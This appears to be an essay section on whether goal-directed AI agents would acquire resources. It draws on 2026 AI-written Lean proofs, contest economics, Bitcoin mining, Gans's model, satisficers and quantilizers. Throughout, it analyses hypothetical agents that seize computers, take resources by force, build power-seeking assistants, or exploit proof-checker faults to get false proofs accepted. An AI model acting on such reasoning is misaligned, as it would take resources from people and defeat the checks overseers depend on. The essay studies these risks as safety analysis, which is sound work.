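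The only published measure of the size of the Riemann hypothesis proof is its length, which is a poor guide to compute. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that five days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

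### Whether more hardware shortens the search

In principle, a machine could look for a proof without any ideas by checking every possible text in order of length. As with guessing long cryptographic keys, extra compute would hardly help. Even if there were only ten ways to write each line, 10^30 times more compute would let the machine search texts just 30 lines longer. The shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 76,000 lines.

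The agents of 2026 instead tried promising approaches, shared what they learned and dropped what failed. More agents can help this kind of search, but it is harder to tell how much. One successful run with 10,000 agents does not show whether 1,000 would have found the same proof in the same time, taken ten times as long or never found it.

Other changes clearly helped. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and proved that a smooth flow can break down in such a fluid too. OpenAI then gave that proof to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents from the other Millennium problems to join them. It also replaced their model with a further-trained version partway through. A system whose objective is to prove one hard theorem might therefore gain more from solving an easier problem first, or from improving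 its own reasoning, than from running more copies of itself.

The machine must also have a reason to finish sooner. If its objective rewards a proof equally whenever it is found, a faster search helps only because something might stop a slower one. Suppose the machine has a 1% chance of being switched off each year. If its search would take 100 years, it has about a 37% chance of finishing, and 100 times more hardware would raise that to 99%. If its search would take 88 hours, it already has a 99.99% chance, so more hardware could add at most a hundredth of a percentage point, and almost any attempt to seize more computers would carry a greater risk than that.

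### How a proof checker works

A machine that has found a proof can stop only if it can verify the proof. In ordinary mathematics, checking proofs is slow. Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap about two months later, and Wiles spent a year repairing it.

A proof checker such as Lean replaces the reviewer with a program. The mathematician or AI first writes the statement of the theorem in precise code, then writes the proof, including every step that a human author would skip as obvious. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions or theorems it has already accepted, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lean normally uses three axioms. One allows a proof to use an element chosen from a collection without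 specifying how it was chosen, and the other two govern when statements or objects count as equal.

The kernel cannot tell whether the statement is the one people meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. Whole numbers in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any proof in Lean, especially one written by AI:

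1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Checking that Lean code states the intended theorem can matter even when nobody is trying to mislead. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counted about 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

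The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four checks. Its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have each been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false theorem. One independent checker verified the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

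### The doubt that remains

Proof checkers can have bugs that make them accept false proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug, which the developers fixed an hour after someone reported it. Another false proof, described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), relied on a fault in Lean's compiler, and anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have noticed an extra one.

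Using several checkers removes most of this doubt, but not all. Lean (2026) warned in its release notes that a proof could exploit both the July bug and an unrelated bug in an outside checker that did not have the first.

An agent whose real goal is to have the proof checker accept something could gain by looking for faults in the checker, whereas an agent that wants to prove the theorem would only deceive itself by doing so. Two agents given the same instruction could therefore use extra compute in opposite ways.

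Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timeline of the run, in which the agents spent some time on doubts of this kind. When their shared platform marked the theorem as proved, several agents queried it again themselves. One then warned the human team that the platform checked theorems separately, so the whole proof needed an independent check. Two theorems might rely on each other, in which case each could pass although neither had a proof. The independent check passed within two days.

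After several such checks, using another computer adds little certainty. Running the 28-minute check again could help rule out a random hardware error, but it would not help rule out a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics, because every checker starts from the same kind of axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency.

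The Fermat project also illustrates how little an agent may gain from checking a theorem it already believes. Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for three decades. An agent that gave the proof a 99.9% chance of being right, and cared only about whether the theorem had a correct proof, could gain at most a thousandth of its total utility by spending six billion tokens on checking it. Anthropic had other reasons for the project, such as learning how to check the growing number of proofs that AI systems write.

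A formal proof may also leave people unsatisfied. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not follow the written proof it accompanies, so checking one does little to verify the other. The theorem is still true if the Lean statement expresses it correctly. In that case, an agent told to settle the question has finished, though one told to supply a correct written argument may have more to do. Alpöge released a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no written version. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

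### Before the price is known

Minsky's machine would have had to decide whether to take the Earth's resources before it knew how much a proof of the Riemann hypothesis required. It could therefore have had reason to take them even if the proof turned out to need far less.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that in July the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the hypothesis would be settled in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it still predicted 2035. Some forecasters had probably not updated their numbers for a while, but hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026.

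Suppose the machine assigns a 90% chance to finding a proof with between 10^7 and 10^37 tokens, and treats each tenfold range as equally likely. Each of the 30 ranges then has a 3% chance of containing the answer. If the machine has used 10^11 tokens without success, it has ruled out four ranges, and the next tenfold increase has a 3.4% chance of producing a proof. That chance rises slightly after each failed increase. If finding a proof were its only objective and nobody could stop it, the machine would keep expanding until it found one or reached the end of the range. If it had instead been 99% sure that 10^12 tokens would be enough, it would have started with at most a 1% chance of needing more.

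A goal that needs few resources can still give an agent a reason to prepare for needing many. A patient machine would normally start with the hardware it had, since it might finish before it needed more. But it would have reason to acquire more first if it expected that to get harder later, perhaps because rivals were taking the same resources or people were becoming more watchful.

Even partway through a proof, it can be hard to tell how much is left. On the fifth morning of the Fermat project, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes, because one agent had already done the hardest part in an earlier proof. They also underestimated some work. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, and another then noticed that it depended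 on a result already estimated to take months.

In the worst case, there is no proof to find. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false, a long enough computation could have found a zero off the critical line. If it had been true but unprovable, a machine could have searched forever without learning that no proof existed. We now know that the hypothesis is not one of these unprovable truths, but a machine starting work in 2025 would not have known that.

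The published compute figures are also probably lower than what a typical hard problem requires because, as in cryptography, researchers publish successes more often than failures. OpenAI's totals are unusually informative because they imply that about 170 billion tokens, more than half, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved one of the six Millennium problems that were open when it began, but the other five did not get a fair trial because it moved agents away from them. Anthropic's six billion tokens for Fermat appear to cover only the attempt that worked.

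None of the figures include the human work done before or during the computation. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. Its staff suggested which versions of the problem to try and passed useful ideas between groups of agents. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to one that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using, though OpenAI denies having seen their work before they released it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it to the setting where the main argument became possible. He said Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

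People also decided how much compute each of these systems received. OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents, and Claude needed encouragement to continue with the Riemann hypothesis after its first 650 ideas failed. For these reasons, the fact that none of them tried to take over the world's computers is only weak evidence about what a machine whose only goal was the proof would do.

### One theorem or as many as possible

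Claude had proved about 30,300 theorems by the time it finished Fermat's Last Theorem, and the final proof used about 29,500 of them. An agent that wants only Fermat's theorem would consider the other roughly 800 wasted effort, and would have no reason to prove another once the proof had passed its checks. If the agent instead wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, it would count all 30,300 and keep proving more.

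The second agent could never run out of theorems to prove. It could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3 and so on without end, and each new computer would add about as many theorems as the last. Agent D in the worked example is in the same situation, which can arise even if the theorems are easy and uninteresting.

More sensible versions of the goal can also be open-ended. The Fermat project used about 200,000 output tokens for each theorem in the final proof. At that rate, the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all its problems would produce about 1.5 million theorems of similar difficulty, and doubling the tokens would double the number of theorems. Returns might increase for a while, because finished theorems make later ones easier. The agents proved roughly 2,000 theorems a day between the second and sixth days of the project and 4,000 a day after that, although easier theorems or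 extra agents could also explain the increase.

Rewriting all existing mathematics in Lean is a less extreme goal. The literature is finite, so an agent could in principle finish, but AI systems are now adding to it quickly. An agent that had to keep up would need more compute whenever other people's systems produced more proofs. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are sympathetic to the project in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but they worry about calls to complete it as fast as possible. They write that, done poorly, it would be "at best, a waste of resources", and would more likely do lasting damage. Their objection depends on caring about the quality of the result, so an agent that only counted theorems would have no such reason to slow down.

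## Goals that depend on outdoing others

A rival objective is scored by comparison with what others achieve. For example, an agent that wants to own more computers than anyone else can't tell how many it needs until it knows how many the others have, and if they buy more, it needs more too. By contrast, whether a key decrypts a message or a proof is valid doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing.

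### Needs that rise with everyone else's

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative needs in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and Keynes thought economic growth might satisfy these within a century. People feel relative needs only if satisfying those needs lifts them above others. Keynes suspected that relative needs might be insatiable, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

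A goal of outdoing others has a definite target at any given moment. An agent that wants to be the richest needs only slightly more than the runner-up, and if it has no rivals, it needs almost nothing. The amount it needs rises only when another agent is also trying to be the richest.

Agents can also compete without wanting to be superior. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in a 1976 book but never clearly defined it. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs the idea as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. When too many people want such a good, they may crowd it until it is less pleasant, bid up its price, or face a longer "obstacle course" to get it, such as extra years of education for the same job. Hirsch thought this competition was often wasteful, since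 people put in more effort for the same number of jobs.

A collector who wants one particular Rembrandt has a threshold goal, since a second painting would add nothing. But the collector has to outbid everyone else who wants it, so doubling everyone's wealth would bring none of them closer to owning it. A paperclip maker avoids this problem as long as steel is plentiful, because any ton of it will do.

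### The Tullock contest

The standard model of such competition comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Corchón's *The theory of contests* illustrates it with two political parties that spend money on advertising to win an election. Neither gets its money back, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Jones's lottery, which roughly predicted the results of Hex games from the players' compute, works the same way.

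If the prize is worth V, an agent spends x and its rivals spend a total of Y, the agent's expected gain is:

**V × x / (x + Y) − x**

One more unit of spending raises the expected prize by V × Y / (x + Y)². The agent should keep spending until this gain falls to one, by the stopping rule, which happens when x = √(VY) − Y. The table shows the result for a prize worth 100 and a single rival.

| Rival spends | Agent's best response | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
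|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A rival's spending encourages the agent to spend more at first, then discourages it, and eventually drives it out. When both spend 25, neither can do better by changing. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. With n equal rivals, each spends:

**(n − 1)V / n²**

| Number of rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected gain |
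|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

As more rivals join, each spends less, but together they spend nearly the full value of the prize. They don't spend more than that, because an agent can always stay out and lose nothing. So no agent will spend more than it expects to win, and everyone's expected winnings add up to one prize. But *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several laboratory experiments in which human competitors together spent more than the prize was worth.

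Diminishing returns reduce total spending in contests. In Corchón's model, an agent's odds of winning depend on its spending raised to a power ε. If ε is no greater than one, total spending is ε times what it would be if ε were one. The chess trend of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an ε of about 0.6, so two equal chess programs would spend about 30% of the prize instead of 50%. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for agents whose costs rise steeply with effort. If costs rise with the square of effort, even a very large number of rivals together spend only half the prize.

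Inequality between rivals also reduces spending. If one of two agents gets ten times as much out of each unit it spends, Corchón's formulas imply that it wins 91% of the time and that each agent spends only about 8% of the prize. The weaker agent has little chance of winning, and the stronger one needs little effort to stay ahead. A competing agent therefore has the most reason to acquire resources when its rivals are about as capable as it is.

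### What the prize does not limit

The value of the prize limits how much utility agents will give up, but not how much steel or computing they will use. *Search Contests* (2026) models a contest in which each contestant makes random draws until it gets one good enough to enter, and the best entry wins. Together, the contestants give up utility equal to the value of the prize, however many of them there are. If the prize is worth 100 units of utility and each draw uses up one unit, they make about 100 draws in total. If each draw instead uses up a thousandth of a unit, they make about 100,000, and nobody's chance of winning improves.

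If the price of machines halved, two equal rivals in a Tullock contest would each buy twice as many and still have an even chance of winning. Agent A in the earlier worked example also bought more machines when the price fell, but its score rose as a result. If machines were free and had no other use, each rival would take every machine it could reach. Bostrom's argument about easily acquired resources applies here too, but in this case the value of an extra machine need not fall as the agents' stocks grow, because only their shares of the total matter.

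An agent that wants to be ahead for its own sake will spend even more, because its rival's loss is as good as its own gain. Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues (2021) studied this in a Tullock contest in *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies*. Suppose two agents compete for 100 units and each spends 25. If one raises its spending to 36, its expected gain falls from 25 to about 23, but its rival's falls from 25 to about 16. An agent that wants to come out ahead would accept the smaller gain because its rival loses more. Cheung and colleagues show that if n equal agents all maximise their lead, each spends n/(n − 1) times what it would spend to maximise its own winnings. With two agents, each spends 50 units, so together they use up the entire prize and gain nothing.

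### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin, a digital currency, runs a contest like this about every ten minutes. Miners use specialised computers to guess numbers. They feed each guess and a batch of recent transactions into a fixed scrambling function, and the guess succeeds if the output is below a target. The first miner to succeed adds the batch, called a block, to the public record and receives 3.125 new coins plus small fees. This system is called proof of work because a valid block is evidence of a great many guesses. Every guess is equally likely to succeed, so a miner's chance of winning is close to its share of all the guesses. *Bitcoin Mining as a Contest* (2017) models mining as a contest in which energy use depends on the reward.

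Every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty of the guessing to keep blocks arriving at roughly the same rate. If every miner doubled its hardware, new coins would appear faster only until the next adjustment. But a miner that was the only one to double its hardware would get a larger share of the new coins, at the others' expense.

This happened on a small scale in November 2026. Miners' total computing power rose by about 8%, blocks arrived faster, and on 27 November the difficulty went up by 7.61%. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that this cut the expected pay for each unit of computing power by 7.08%. Miners that kept the same computing power now earned less.

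A Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), put the Bitcoin network's total computing power on 23 November at 1,033 exahashes a second, or about a billion trillion guesses. *The Matthew Effect in Computation Contests* (2019) put it at 48 exahashes a second in early 2019. Miners were therefore making more than 21 times as many guesses for a quarter as many new coins per block. Each block was worth roughly four times as much in dollars because the price of a coin had risen. Better chips, which let miners make more guesses for the same money, probably explain most of the remaining growth.

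The value of the prize limits spending here too. In November, miners earned $29.36 a day for each petahash per second of computing power, or about $30 million a day in total, and they cannot spend more than that for long. When the price of bitcoin fell, some miners switched off their less efficient machines, and total computing power dropped by about 8% in a year, the first annual fall since China banned mining in 2021. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026), difficulty peaked in October 2025 and was about 20% lower by mid-June 2026, before partly recovering.

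Bitcoin's price fell much further than the computing power used to mine it. A coin sold for more than $100,000 when mining difficulty peaked in October 2025 and for about $59,000 in late November 2026, when difficulty was only 7% below that peak. Miners had already paid for most of their machines, so it made sense to keep running any that earned more than their electricity cost. An agent that acquires resources for a contest may similarly keep them long after the prize has shrunk.

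Mining protects the record of payments. Anyone with more than half the computing power could rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice. Budish (2025) argues in *Trust at Scale* that the system is secure only if an attack would cost more than it earned, so payments to miners have to grow in proportion to the value an attacker could steal.

### Defending a modest goal

An agent that does not want to beat anyone may still need resources to protect what it has. Agent E in the worked example needed only 32 machines. Suppose a raider tries to take them, and E's chance of keeping them equals its share of the total resources the two commit to the fight. If the raider commits one unit, E needs to commit 99 for a 99% chance of keeping its machines, and 999 for a 99.9% chance. If the raider commits ten units, E needs ten times as much for the same chance. E's own work still needs only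 32 machines, but the amount it needs for defence depends on the raider's resources and on how much risk of losing the machines E will accept.

The value of E's goal still limits its spending. E values its machines at 20 units of utility. If each unit it spends on defence reduces its utility by one, its best response to a raider that spends one unit is to spend about 3.5 and accept a 22% chance of losing the machines. If spending on defence didn't reduce its utility, E would have no such reason to stop.

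Rivals, unlike meteorites, can adapt to an agent's defences. They may also be unable to tell whether an agent is arming itself for defence or for attack. Two agents with modest goals could then keep adding weapons because each feared the other, even though neither wanted anything the other had, and models of a lone agent leave out this possibility.

### Gans's model of self-restraint

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans examines when an AI would acquire the power to take other agents' resources. He starts with a "jungle economy", in which any agent can take everything from any weaker one. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every human takes everything if even the total supply of resources would not fully satisfy its goal. If its goal needs less than the total, it leaves some resources for people.

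Gans then assumes that the AI must build up its strength from nothing, using resources it could have turned into paperclips. If overtaking the next person uses 6 units and that person has 10, the AI gains by continuing. If overtaking them uses 12, the AI stops, unless the people beyond have enough to make up the difference. The AI can also use only what it has already gathered for each step. It ends up with everything if, at every level of strength, the next step brings in more than it uses.

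For the hopeful part of the argument, Gans adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. A paperclip maker that switched on such an AI would face the same problem as people who switch on a paperclip maker. The new AI would be stronger, would have a different goal, and would take the paperclip maker's resources. So the paperclip maker doesn't switch it on. It may still create AIs that do research, since they have no power to take anything from it. Without an AI that specialises in gaining power, it has to get its resources through voluntary trade, which leaves people no worse off.

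Gans argues that even if the paperclip maker designed its power-seeking assistant to hand over everything it acquires, the assistant could never be certain its work was finished and would keep gathering power in case it needed more. This is the problem of residual doubt, and here it harms the paperclip maker. Gans admits that the conclusion fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, but leaves open whether an AI could do this. Gans also says that the paper is not a call for complacency.

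An AI might copy itself, and copies that all want to make paperclips would not conflict over what to make. The model does not account for this, for people who build a power-seeking AI directly, or for a second AI that might build one first. It also assumes that taking resources by force uses none up and that weaker agents cannot unite against a stronger one.

Gans's proof treats betrayal as certain, so it compares making some paperclips with making none. Suppose instead that the paperclip maker has enough steel for a million paperclips, and that an assistant, if loyal, could bring it enough for 10^55. A maker that values every paperclip equally should then risk using the assistant if the chance of loyalty is better than one in 10^49. An AI satisfied with a million paperclips would have no reason to take that risk. The argument for self-restraint is therefore weakest for the open-ended goals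 that Gans had in mind.

### What weakens the pressure

Agents need fewer resources for self-defence if defence is easier than attack. Let q be the defender's chance of keeping some property when both sides spend the same amount. If both sides value it equally, Corchón's results imply that each spends q × (1 − q) of the property's value.

| Defender's chance with equal spending | Each side spends | Total spending |
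|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% of the value | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 18% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

Encryption is an extreme case, since using a good code takes almost no compute and breaking it takes more than anyone has. But the formula is symmetrical, so if the defender's chance of winning is only 10%, each side again spends just 9% of the value, and the defender usually loses. A defender in that position might do better to strike first, or to take the raider's resources before the raider can use them.

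Enforceable property rights let many owners share one defence. Budish contrasts Bitcoin with trust based on the rule of law, which has economies of scale because the same courts and police can deter theft from millions of people. Each owner then needs to contribute only a little. Gans adds that AIs might support property rights voluntarily if they gain more from being protected than they would from violating those rights. This arrangement works only while nobody is strong enough to defeat the enforcers.

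Agents compete less when they can gain more by working or trading. In Corchón's model of entry, agents keep joining a contest until they can expect to gain no more from it than from productive work. If the prize is worth 100 and productive work brings in one unit, ten agents compete for the prize and spend 90 between them. If productive work brings in 25, only two compete, and they spend 50. Vallstrom adds that agents with diminishing returns lose little by giving or trading away resources they hardly need, so an agent with a modest goal may be able to buy what it wants from an agent with plenty.

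Trade cannot give two agents sole first place at the same time, but they could agree to compete less. If two rivals for a prize worth 100 each spend 10 instead of 25, both still have an even chance, and each one's expected gain rises from 25 to 40. But either could then secretly raise its spending to about 22 and expect to gain 47. The agreement is likely to last only if each can see the other's spending and respond.

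## Agents that stop at good enough

People rarely look for the best option available. Someone who needs a flat inspects a few and takes one that is good enough. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called this satisficing. An AI system that satisficed might stop acquiring resources once it had an acceptable result, even if a better one were possible. Researchers have designed several kinds of agent on this principle, and others have tested whether existing AI models stop when they reach a target.

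### Simon's house seller

*Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces satisficing to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon contrasted the idea with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which action leads to the best attainable outcome. Simon thought real people often just sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and he called the boundary the aspiration level.

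In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An obvious objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

In a 1956 sequel, Simon described a simple creature that wanders around looking for food. To survive, it only has to find food often enough, and it can do that with a rule for exploring and a rule for stopping to eat, without ranking all its options. Simon concluded that "organisms adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize.'"

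The house seller may have a fixed rule to accept the first offer of at least $15,000, whatever waiting might bring. Or the seller may be trying to get as much as possible, allowing for the time and trouble of waiting, and $15,000 may be the point where a better offer stops being worth the wait. Someone who saw only the sale could not tell which policy the seller was following. But if waiting became easier, a seller with the fixed rule would still accept $15,000, while one weighing the trouble of waiting would hold out for more.

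### When looking gets cheaper

The second policy is a problem in optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to end a search. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent sees them one at a time, and each look reduces its utility by c. If the agent has an offer worth s, the next one is better with a probability of 1 − s, and by (1 − s)/2 on average when it is. One more look therefore brings an expected gain of (1 − s)²/2. The agent should stop when this gain is no larger than c, so the best standard is:

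**s = 1 − √(2c)**

The agent needs 1/(1 − s) looks on average to find an offer that meets this standard.

| Utility lost per look | Best standard | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Total utility lost by looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

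When each look uses a hundredth of the resources it did before, the agent looks ten times as often. Its demand for looks is inversely proportional to the square root of the resources each one uses, the same relation as for agents B and C in the first worked example. An agent that stops for this reason is really a maximiser. It holds back less when resources are easier to get, and it would never stop if looking used none.

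The restraint is weaker still when offers have no upper limit. If offers follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best standard is ln(1/c) and the agent looks 1/c times on average. It therefore averages about 200 looks at c = 0.005 and about 20,000 at c = 0.00005.

An agent with a fixed standard of 0.9 takes ten looks on average, however much each look reduces its utility. This is more dependable when the reduction is small, but it can waste resources when the reduction is large. If each look reduced utility by 0.125, the agent would lose 1.25 units on average to find an offer worth less than one. If someone set its standard at 1.1, it would search forever, because no offer is worth that much.

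Simon suggested that people raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are not. This prevents endless searching, but it also means that standards rise as searching becomes easier. A designer who wanted a dependable limit on an AI system's demand for resources would have to keep its standards from rising in this way.

An agent that falls short of its target may also return to options it has abandoned. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) models an agent that chooses repeatedly between uncertain options while its target is still unmet. When the agent stops trying an option, its estimate of that option's value gradually moves towards the target, so the option starts to look worth trying again, even though the agent keeps all its old data.

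### The value of another thought

An agent can also search by thinking. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's choice of action, minus what the agent loses by delaying.

For example, a delivery robot can take a road that always takes 30 minutes, or another that is equally likely to take 20 or 50. If it has to choose now, it takes the first road. If a calculation could reveal how long the second road will take today, the robot would take that road half the time, and its average journey would fall from 30 minutes to 25. The calculation is worth doing if it takes less than five minutes.

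If the second road took either 32 or 38 minutes, the calculation would be worthless even if computing were free, because the robot would take the first road either way. An agent that applies Russell and Wefald's rule can therefore stop calculating however cheap resources become. Often, though, more thought still has a small chance of changing the agent's decision, and then the price of compute matters.

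Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so Russell and Wefald suggested that the agent consider one computation at a time, as if it would act immediately afterwards. With this shortcut, the robot may stop too early, just like an agent that considers one machine at a time. For example, if it needs readings from two traffic cameras to learn anything useful, it may see no value in checking either one.

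### Armstrong's argument

A fixed standard for what is good enough does not depend on prices, but an agent that can change its own code might remove that standard. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that values every paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine. It would accept a 90% chance of making ten.

A maximiser with the same utility function as a satisficer would, by definition, achieve at least as much expected utility. So if the satisficer has an acceptable plan, turning itself into a maximiser that carries out that plan or finds a better one would also be acceptable. This might be the easiest option, since the maximiser would do the rest of the planning. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers rule out every version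 of this move.

The main argument shows only that a satisficer has no reason not to become a maximiser, not that it wants to become one, as the title claims. A commenter called BruceyB gave a case where it does have a reason to. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer, Sally would have to accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, below her standard. A maximiser would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected total of nine, so Sally can meet her standard only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

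Other commenters pointed out that Sally could judge whole strategies instead of single moves. Refusing the nine and taking the ten is a strategy with an expected total of nine, so she could adopt it at the start and stick to it without rewriting herself. She would then act like a maximiser in this game. But when several strategies met her standard, she could still choose between them on other grounds, such as which disturbed the world least.

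Another reply is that Armstrong should have limited the value of paperclips instead of their expected number. An agent that accepts any expected total of nine or more would take a one in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected total is ten. An agent that placed no value on paperclips after the ninth would see almost no value in that gamble. Armstrong answered that this second agent is just a maximiser with bounded utility, which may keep counting its paperclips obsessively because of residual doubt.

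Requiring the agent to stay above its standard in future does not help either. According to Armstrong, it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the standard, because its expected utility cannot fall if it never learns anything new. Commenters added that a satisficer might leave its own code unchanged and build a maximising assistant, which could keep working long after the satisficer had met its standard.

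How serious these problems are depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable plans, which its standard doesn't determine. If it takes the first acceptable plan it thinks of, as Simon's seller takes the first acceptable offer, its choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. An agent that considers buying steel before rewriting its own code will usually buy steel.

If a satisficer picks at random among the plans that meet its standard, its chance of seizing resources is the share of those plans that involve doing so. Suppose 50 plans meet its standard and ten of them involve seizing resources. It then seizes resources one time in five. If its standard were so high that only those ten plans met it, it would always seize resources. Alexander Turner has extended his symmetry results to satisficers, which tend to seek power when most of the ways to meet their standard depend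 on it. A modest standard is safer because there are usually more harmless ways to meet it.

### Quantilizers

*Quantilizers* (2015), by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, introduced a more careful way of choosing at random. Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a human worker, would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore chooses from the best tenth of what the worker might do.

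A quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q and drops the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the worker. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the worker's, or 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The table shows a hypothetical worker who has four ways to make paperclips, and how often each agent would choose them.

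| Action | Paperclips made | Worker | 0.1-quantilizer | 0.01-quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend wire by hand | 10 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Buy a machine | 50 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rent a workshop | 100 | 9.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Steal a factory | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

When the worker doesn't steal the factory, they make about 31 paperclips on average. The 0.1-quantilizer nearly always makes 100, but it is ten times as likely as the worker to steal the factory. If the factory could make a trillion paperclips instead of a million, the quantilizer would still steal it only 1% of the time, because stealing was already at the top of its ranking. Its chance of stealing doesn't rise as resources become more rewarding, as long as the base distribution stays the same.

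MIRI argues that quantilizers can also avoid the problem Armstrong described. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a human worker would hardly ever do it, so neither would a quantilizer.

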